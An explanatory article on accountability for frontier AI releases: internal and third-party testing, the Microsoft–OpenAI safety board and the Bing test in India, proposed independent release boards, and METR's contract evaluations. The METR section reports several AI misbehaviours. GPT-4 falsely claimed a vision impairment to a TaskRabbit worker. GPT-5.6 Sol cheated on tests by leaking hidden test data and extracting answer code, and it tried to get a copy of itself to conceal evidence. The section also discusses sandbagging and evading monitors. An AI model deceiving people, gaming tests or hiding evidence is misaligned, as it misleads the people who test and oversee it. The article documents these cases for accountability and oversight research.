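# Pre-deployment accountability for generative AI and its relation to third-party assessment

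## What it means to answer for a model before its release

Pre-deployment accountability for generative AI is a set of rules, settled before a company offers a model to customers or the public, about who must justify the release, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequences. Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that produce text, images, computer code or other material on request. In recent years developers, the companies that train these models and decide on their release, have let outside organisations test some of them before release. This third-party assessment does not by itself oblige anybody to act on the findings. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, because a serious fault in one could do the most harm.

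### From training to release

A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff often start using it at this stage for their own coding and research, well before customers can. A rule that takes effect only at public launch does not cover this internal deployment.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual testing as two stages, both run by internal teams. The teams first measure dangerous capabilities, such as how far the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Then they check the mitigations, which are safeguards meant to keep users away from those capabilities, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Developers publish a policy, called a safety framework, that ties dangerous capabilities to required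 safeguards.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets an internal Safety Advisory Group ask for a "deep dive" with more expert testing, so the decision to investigate further is made inside the company. When the developer releases the model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards.

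*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: a system that nobody outside the company can use, staged release, a hosted website, access for programmers, a model that anyone can download, and a model whose training data and code are also open. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while doing research with outside partners. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. A company can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so problems found after the weights are out are found too late to change who has them.

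Changes after the first launch also need checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes full audits against stated standards at four levels of assurance, notes that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

### Insiders, contractors and independent testers

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in Europe, classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. First-party audits are done inside the organisation that built the system, second-party audits by a contractor such as a big accounting firm, and third-party audits by an organisation with no contract with the developer. Taken strictly, this definition of "third-party" excludes nearly all outside testing before release, because testers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and usually have to sign an agreement to get it. The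 term "third-party assessment" usually has a broader meaning, covering testing or review by any organisation outside the developer, paid or unpaid. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and readers can learn little about it from the label alone.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a policy report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, acknowledges that insiders have the relevant material at hand and that their testing methods were then more mature than those of outsiders. But the effect of an internal test depends on how news of it travels within the company and how much management cares. People who assess themselves may also be lenient. The agency concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop in October 2024 that "companies write their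 own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

Accountability before release can be divided into two layers. The first is the developer's own testing, safety policy and release sign-off. The second is outside evaluation arranged before the release, together with the rules on what follows from its findings. Without those rules, an outside evaluation gives the developer more information but leaves the release decision with the developer. The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers, numbered differently.

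### An actor, a forum and a consequence

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or a journalist. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use to mean little more than good behaviour. Bovens wanted a way to establish whether officials of the European Union answered to anyone.

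Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences for the actor. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, since without them the actor is only volunteering information. The forum does not have to punish anyone. Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like ruinous publicity, and they can include a veto over the actor's decision. They can also come from outside the forum. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, typically investigates and recommends but cannot enforce, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

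A system card does not meet this definition. The developer chooses what to include and addresses it to the general public, and nobody in particular has the standing to question it. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, which can give a forum the information it needs but does not create one. An outside evaluator looks more like the audit office Bovens describes, and it does not need a veto as long as somebody else has the power to act on its findings.

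The definition is hard to apply before a release because Bovens regards accountability as retrospective, with actors accounting for what they have done. But he allows that the line between accounting for past and future actions is thin. Ministers may have to justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they travel to Brussels, and change it if the committee is not convinced. He cites the Danish committee on European affairs as a very active example. A developer about to release a model is in much the same position, since it accounts for tests it has already run and for a decision it is about to make. An order not to release the model that required no explanation from the developer would be control without accountability, which Bovens treats as only one form of control.

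He also describes a "problem of many hands", which applies fully to model releases. Testers, safety staff, product managers and executives all contribute, so an outsider can hardly tell whose judgement let a fault through. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or each individual for their own share. Rules that require a named person to sign the release settle in advance who will be held responsible.

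Ellen Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) also separates evaluating a system from holding somebody to account for it. She drafted it with staff at NTIA, a US agency, after a consultation that drew more than 1,400 comments. She describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences from liability law, regulation and the market. She calls disclosure and evaluation "inputs" to accountability. In a note, she quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which writes that "assessments are themselves not a form of accountability".

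Goodman is a little more cautious than Bovens, since her glossary says accountability "may require" enforceable consequences, and most of her report deals with the inputs. The report recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems as needed, in some cases before release, but concedes that there were too few mature auditing practices to require this for every high-risk system at once. Even with such a requirement, nobody can identify every risk before deployment, as NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) acknowledges.

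An assessment without the rest of the accountability process can be harmful as well as inadequate. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites a warning from the researcher Abeba Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use an audit to give a false impression of accountability.

### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the evaluation and the rule each contribute. Suppose a model has a serious fault. The developer's internal tests miss it 20% of the time. When the tests do find it, managers play it down and release the model anyway 25% of the time.

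Call the chance of missing the fault *m* and the chance of ignoring a known fault *g*. The developer stops the release only if it both finds the fault and acts on it, so the chance that the faulty model goes out is

$1-(1-m)(1-g)$

With *m* = 0.20 and *g* = 0.25 this is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%.

If internal tests miss 20% of faults and an independent evaluator misses 30% of those, both miss a fault 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time. Alternatively, the internal tests could stay as they are, and a binding rule could cut the share of known faults that are ignored from 25% to 5%. The two measures could also be combined.

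| Chance that the faulty model goes out | Known faults ignored 25% of the time | Binding rule: ignored 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests only | 40% | 24% |
| Internal tests and independent evaluator | 29.5% | 10.7% |

With these numbers, the rule reduces the risk more than the evaluator does, though different numbers could reverse that. Whatever the numbers, each makes the other more valuable. Here, the evaluator lowers the risk by 10.5 percentage points when managers can ignore the findings and by 13.3 when they mostly cannot. Even a perfect evaluator would leave the risk at 25% if managers kept treating bad news the same way.

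This result depends on the outsider finding faults that the insiders missed. If the outsider merely repeats the developer's tests, it misses the same faults, the miss rate stays at 20%, and the bottom row's figures return to those in the top row. (A repeat could still expose a developer that misreports its results, which the example leaves out.) Real evaluators fall somewhere between these two cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, lists different subject knowledge and new approaches to finding flaws among the benefits of bringing in outsiders.

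A binding rule can also backfire. BSA, a software trade association, told NTIA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would lead them to examine themselves less thoroughly, and the same could happen if every fault found threatened a launch date. In the example, the rule's benefit disappears if it leads internal testers to miss about 37% of faults instead of 20%. This is a reason to have an outside assessor as well as the rule, since an outsider's diligence should not depend on the launch.

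### Seven questions for any arrangement

The same seven questions apply to a company's voluntary promise and to a statute:

1. When did the parties agree to the arrangement?
2. Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?
3. What access does the evaluator get, and how much time?
4. Did anybody fix the criteria before the results came in?
5. Who may publish the findings?
6. Who must respond to them, and who can delay the release?
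7. What happens if somebody breaks the promise?

A developer that waits to decide whether to seek outside evaluation can see its own results first. The OpenAI framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides for outside evaluation "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", for example based on the company's own capabilities report, and then only "when available and feasible". Evaluators can set some terms themselves. For example, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, applies the same published principles to every assessment.

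Frontier companies currently choose and pay their own evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency went to another. The paper proposes a compulsory fund, paid for by the companies, whose separate administrator would pick the evaluator. Much of what this would require does not exist yet. Chowdhury has a stake in the outcome because her own organisation does evaluations, but companies still have an incentive to shop for favourable results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a less demanding standard that a private contract could meet today, under which evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends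 on the result.

How much a clean result shows depends on the evaluators' access and time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of Anthropic's 2025 models. A short period allows basic prompting and can reveal obvious weaknesses, but evaluators need longer to design a test, adapt it to the model and debug it, which may delay the launch. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding what the evaluator asked for.

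If nobody writes down beforehand what would count as a bad result, a developer that gets one can always decide afterward that it was acceptable. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, urged in its comment to NTIA that companies testing their own models state publicly which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they would do if they found them. Fixed criteria can miss a danger that nobody thought of. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators explore beyond the plan as long as their reports separate those results from the results of the planned tests.

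*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and calls clear reporting an emerging prerequisite for accountable governance. But full reports can contain trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the model. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a structured statement of the test's scope, result and limits. Under any such scheme, it matters a great deal who decides what to leave out.

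Most arrangements are weakest on the power to delay a release. Kalkar and colleagues would have the company either correct a problem or dispute it with reasons, after which the evaluator retests. They call the evaluator's findings "evidence, not verdicts" and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows. That is a sensible division of labour where such bodies have the authority and act before the launch. Otherwise, the evidence goes back to the company that wants to release the model, and the 25% in the example does not change.

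The consequences of breaking a promise depend mostly on whether it was made in a blog post, a contract or a law. *Can AI be Accountable?* cites the British data protection regulator's fine on TikTok for improper use of children's data as a case where scrutiny led to a penalty, and in that case a statute backed the regulator. A developer that skips an outside test it had only announced risks some bad press if people notice.

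## Boards that must approve a release: the Microsoft–OpenAI safety board and the proposal for an independent one

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board that had to approve the release of their most capable models. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2019 and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release the same model to the public. About a year after the board was set up, Microsoft tested one of those models on the public without the board's approval.

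### What the joint board had to approve

The companies described this Deployment Safety Board to the British government in October 2023, before a summit on AI safety. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". It had no say in whether to train a model. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies set the thresholds together, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its later use in other products.

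For each review, staff prepared files showing how they had looked for, measured and managed the model's risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each of its own products and could add further safeguards around the model. OpenAI counted GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, as the first release that needed the board's approval. Microsoft said the board had by then reviewed several frontier models.

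In these accounts, neither company named the board's members or explained how the board voted, how many seats each company held, or how many votes a release needed. An outsider therefore could not tell whether one company could block the other.

The Microsoft–OpenAI board fits part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because staff had to justify a release to a body that could refuse it. But both companies earned money from the same models, and the public saw neither the evidence nor the decisions. The board was a stricter version of the first layer, adding a business partner's check to the developer's own.

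### The Bing test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4, without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. The public learned of this only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to The New York Times. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied.

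Microsoft changed its account within about two months of the denial. On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

OpenAI's part in the test is less clear. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In its 2023 description of the board, OpenAI mentioned "valuable lessons" from the review of GPT-4 but not the test that had bypassed the board.

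Indian users may have seen the results of such testing well before anyone outside the companies knew what it was. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude and said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, though it resembled what users of the new Bing met after its launch in February 2023. That month the Times put a columnist's alarming conversation with Sydney on its front page. A Microsoft spokesperson said the name came from an older chat feature, based on "earlier models", that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. It is not known which model Gupta was talking to.

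Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of the Times conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but Gupta's complaint had been on the company's own forum for nearly three months. Microsoft blamed very long chats for part of the problem and capped their length only after the launch. The Deployment Safety Board might not have foreseen the behaviour, and might have approved the Indian test anyway. But a review would at least have given somebody a reason to ask what the test had found before Bing was released more widely.

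### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI also had a board of directors, which governed the company and could dismiss Altman. One independent director learned of the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Windows Central. The New Yorker identified her as Tasha McCauley. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the missed review was "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam.

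The directors also came to doubt what Altman told them about approvals. In the winter of 2022 he said that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* cites a New Yorker account in which Toner asked for the documents and found that the most controversial features lacked approval.

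These accounts agree on the main point, but both may come from Toner, who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned. The companies have not published the documents that would settle the matter. Toner has also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports interviews in which she argued that a board can't do its work if it can't trust the chief executive, who is its main source of information.

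### Whether the joint board still meets

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. The last known public reference to its role is in a letter OpenAI sent to a group of senators on 31 July 2024. Warren and Trahan quoted the letter a week later and asked Altman what the capability threshold was and how the board reached decisions, so Congress still knew neither three years after the board's founding.

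OpenAI has since described a different release process. Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026, it said this policy remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The joint board may have lapsed or may still operate without public disclosure.

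OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September 2024, when it went from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Its members are not Altman's subordinates, which is an improvement on a panel of employees. Like Toner, however, they depend on OpenAI's staff to tell them what the company is about to release.

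### The Stanford proposals

Researchers at Stanford had meanwhile suggested putting an outside body between developers and the people who test their models. The idea first appeared in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on models that developers can adapt to many uses. It drew on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, during which eight months of testing had exposed "some but by no means all" of the model's capabilities and limitations.

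The report recommends that audits take place during a staged release, and that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose who gets early access. A developer that chose the testers itself could be accused of favouritism and of managing public opinion about its product. A neutral board could pick testers from a wider range of disciplines and sectors. The proposal does not specify who would sit on the board.

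The board would also protect testers who report bad news. An auditor who wants to examine a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, because the developer can quietly leave critics off the next list of testers. The developer could not do this if the board drew up the list. The Stanford proposal makes this point cautiously, saying that a board could reduce any "perception" that auditors risk losing access for sharing "unflattering outputs". The proposed board would only decide who saw the model first and could not refuse a release.

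Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that whoever controls access "holds de-facto veto power over any scrutinizing activity". They argued that a developer has to give up some control over how its examiners are chosen and paid, what they may ask, what they can access, and how their findings are used. A staged release board would choose the examiners and control their access, but unless it also set the terms of their contracts, a developer could still bar them from publishing.

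*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), by four Stanford researchers, set out a more detailed scheme for a narrower purpose. It proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access to models, but not product launches. The board's members would come from universities, industry and civil society, and would know both the technology and its social effects. Developers would have seats, because a board without them might lose touch with practice. They would not dominate it, because it would then not deserve public trust.

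Under this scheme, a developer first announces which models are available and what research it most wants. A researcher submits a two- or three-page proposal setting out the aims, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, judge its scientific merit, importance and treatment of ethics. The chairs then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it, and the developer makes the final decision. Shared norms were expected to develop from many such cases, much as they might from a series of rulings.

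Because the developer makes the final decision, a critic has less protection here than under the 2021 proposal. The developer could reject a researcher who had embarrassed it, but only against the board's recommendation. Liang and colleagues wanted any such departure to be visible to the wider community. Bovens accepts this kind of informal consequence, but its force depends on whether anyone cares enough to complain.

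*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) includes the option of a board that rules on model releases. Like the committees that approve research on human subjects, it could assess a model's risks itself, check reviews done by others, or commission an outside review. Its effectiveness would depend on its members' expertise, its resources and whether its decisions were binding.

### What a board can and cannot stop

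A board's power to make binding decisions is of little use if nobody asks it for one, and in India nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had both the model and the users, and neither this board nor an independent one would have had its own means of stopping the company from giving those users access.

In the invented example in the previous section, a binding rule reduced the chance of releasing a faulty model from 40% to 24%. If half of the faulty models never reach the board and are handled as they were before the rule, the chance is 32%, halfway between the two figures, and the rule loses half its benefit. This could happen even if few releases overall skipped the board, since managers have most reason to avoid it with the models they expect trouble over.

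A board therefore needs some way to learn of releases that nobody has brought to it, and this matters as much as its voting rules. In the Indian case, employees told a director privately and eventually told the press. Warren and Trahan pointed out that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI told senators that it had dropped those terms and had opened an anonymous reporting line in March 2024.

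An internal board also answers to the people it is meant to restrain. Executives who want a launch can usually replace its members, overrule them or decide what evidence they see. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a chart showing who could veto a product and who could overrule the veto, which is a good test of any such board. Moving the board outside the company helps only if the company does not choose and pay its members. Anderljung and colleagues cite the auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, who were formally outsiders but failed to report its fraud, partly because they were not independent of its managers.

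Companies have reasonable objections to an outside board, most obviously that it would slow releases. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for frontier models, the time GPT-4 had spent in evaluation before its release. A developer that launches several models a year would find that very hard to accept. They suggested matching the scrutiny to the risk, as in aviation, where regulators examine changes to an existing aircraft less closely than a new design. But they also blame a rushed certification in part for the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which was a modification of an older aircraft. A board that approved "minor" model updates with little scrutiny could make the same mistake.

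Confidentiality is easier to deal with. A leak of an unreleased model's weights, or of the methods used to build it, could help competitors and criminals. But testers can often work through an interface that the developer controls, without holding a copy of the model. Liang and colleagues also describe having the developer's staff run tests for a researcher, though this is slow and rules out research that needs back-and-forth with the model. The board would mainly need to see the results.

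GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, told NTIA in the consultation behind Goodman's report that too few experts could audit such models and that no established criteria existed. A board needs fewer specialists than a testing laboratory because it can commission the tests and judge the reports. But without criteria, its refusals will look arbitrary and its approvals will mean little. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) urged standards organisations or industry bodies to write criteria for decisions about sharing models.

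The objection about legal responsibility is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues hold that developers are primarily responsible for the safety of their systems, but a company that had a board's approval could point to it if something went wrong. The board would become one more of Bovens's "many hands". Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the final decision with the developer, but then the board can't stop a release. A better compromise would let the board refuse a release but never require or guarantee one, so that the company stayed answerable for whatever it released.

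No independent release board of these kinds appears to exist at the end of 2026. Developers have adopted staged release without the proposed neutral party. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that many models pass through internal use, trusted outside testers and limited markets before general release, and found that seven developers disclosed their stages. Developers generally still choose the trusted testers themselves. The independent board committees that American companies promised in 2026 work through each developer's own board of directors, as does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

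## Testing by contract before release: METR and the developers

Without an independent release board, outside testing of unreleased models has grown out of private agreements between developers and a few specialist organisations. The oldest continuing agreement involves METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR's list of published model tests begins on 17 March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and runs to September 2026. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it free access to their models.

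### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In early 2023 METR was a team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could gain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down. A small program around the model let it run code and hand work to copies of itself. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

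The team found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. But OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that the testers could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task) and did not have the final version, which could take in longer texts. Long tasks require a model to keep track of more text, so the released model may have been better at self-replication than the one the team tested.

METR's next listed report, on GPT-4o, came nearly 17 months later. By September 2026 the list had reached 15 reports, 12 of them with the developer's cooperation. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested after their release without the companies' involvement. Agreeing to a test of one model does not commit a developer to a test of the next, and the list has no report on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

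In August 2025, METR asked more broadly whether GPT-5, or models OpenAI might soon build from it, could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. It focused on two possible routes to this, through AI that made AI researchers more than ten times faster or AI that could acquire and defend its own resources. It found that further small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to create either danger.

A tester who reaches a model only through an interface can't tell whether training taught it to hide its abilities, or whether the developer's staff know how to get better results from it. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating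 and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed what the public report on GPT-5 left out after OpenAI's review. The redactions included the checklist's specific language and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August, six days before METR published. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

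The next report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, gives a better idea of what METR wanted OpenAI to confirm. METR summarised OpenAI's assurances in a table:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically.
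- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight.

METR assumed the developer's statements were true without verifying them. They are still useful because a specific assurance could embarrass the company if it turned out to be false. They are also the part of the arrangement closest to Bovens's definition of accountability, since the developer had to answer questions that someone else had chosen. But METR described no penalty for a false answer.

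### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is how long the task takes a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR gets most of its human times by having contractors do the tasks, which are mainly in software. It then runs the model on every task, inside a program that lets the model issue commands and see the results. Finally, it fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

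$p(t)=\dfrac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds four times in five on tasks of about 30 minutes, its 80% horizon. Setting *p* = 0.8 in the formula gives (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1/4, so *β* is ln 4 / ln(162/30), or about 0.8. This slope is gentle enough that the model would still complete about 15% of tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon.

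The measure matters because it has grown steadily. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR projected this kind of growth forward and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose either of the two dangers it was worried about. The projection depended on the trend holding, and METR wrote that it could not rule out a break.

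### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one test

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 26 June 2026. The model was not yet on general release, and thezvi noted in *GPT-5.6* that at first only users approved by the White House could use it.

OpenAI gave METR much more access and information than ARC Evals had in 2023. METR had the final checkpoint, which is the finished model, and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. Refusals can make a model look less able than it is, so testers need the railfree version to see what the model can do. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex coding software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's company-wide risk assessment.

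The model's cheating then complicated the test. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard test program.

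The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may have just found a quicker way. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR can mark only the cheating it detects, so even the lowest figure may include some undetected shortcuts.

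The shape of the curve makes the problem worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. If *β* is still about 0.8, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours completes 43% of 16-hour tasks, one with a horizon of 71 hours completes 77%, and one with a horizon of 270 hours completes 91%. On five tasks, the difference between a horizon of a day and a half of work and one of nearly seven weeks is whether the model succeeds at about two or at four or five.

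Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success had raised METR's estimate of its horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR noted that the wording of a task and the prompts in the test program can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

The difficulty persisted. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

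### What METR concluded anyway

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It did not believe the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that the model reached "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

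METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are weaker evidence than a measurement of its own. The scores came from the company whose model METR was checking. The trend describes earlier models, and evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from that trend. In the invented example, repeating the developer's tests added nothing, and relying on its scores is little better.

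The conclusion was probably right all the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Thezvi also placed the model short of Mythos, though he was reading OpenAI's own system card. What the test itself could not do was rule out the alternative. METR had called horizons below 20 hours too short to be dangerous in November 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that line if cheating counts as failure and far above it on either of the other treatments. (The task set had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.)

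METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of the model had caught other misbehaviour, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had told METR about this misbehaviour, and METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch it, it would probably catch worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, because such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions.

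This argument depends on the model being bad at hiding its misbehavior. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. But such models might simply be better behaved, and a tester using an interface for a few weeks would have trouble telling the difference. Transformer highlighted a finding by Apollo Research, another early tester, that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware without mentioning it. METR itself saw substantial reasoning about the test environment.

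METR concluded that the usual testing before release cannot give a conclusive answer, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Who approves the text

METR did the evaluation under OpenAI's standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that these reviewers would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions about safety alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish any part that relied only on information already public.

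But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on anything else. METR therefore warned readers not to take the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability that the public can be relying on". METR still supported the arrangement because it thought developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and it was useful to try out this kind of evaluation before adding the "friction" of a formal oversight role.

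OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. A tester may use its results in noncommercial research, but only after OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, the outputs of any model that is not public when the tester wants to publish, and whatever the tester discovered by using that model. A tester who found a serious fault before launch would therefore need the company's permission to disclose it.

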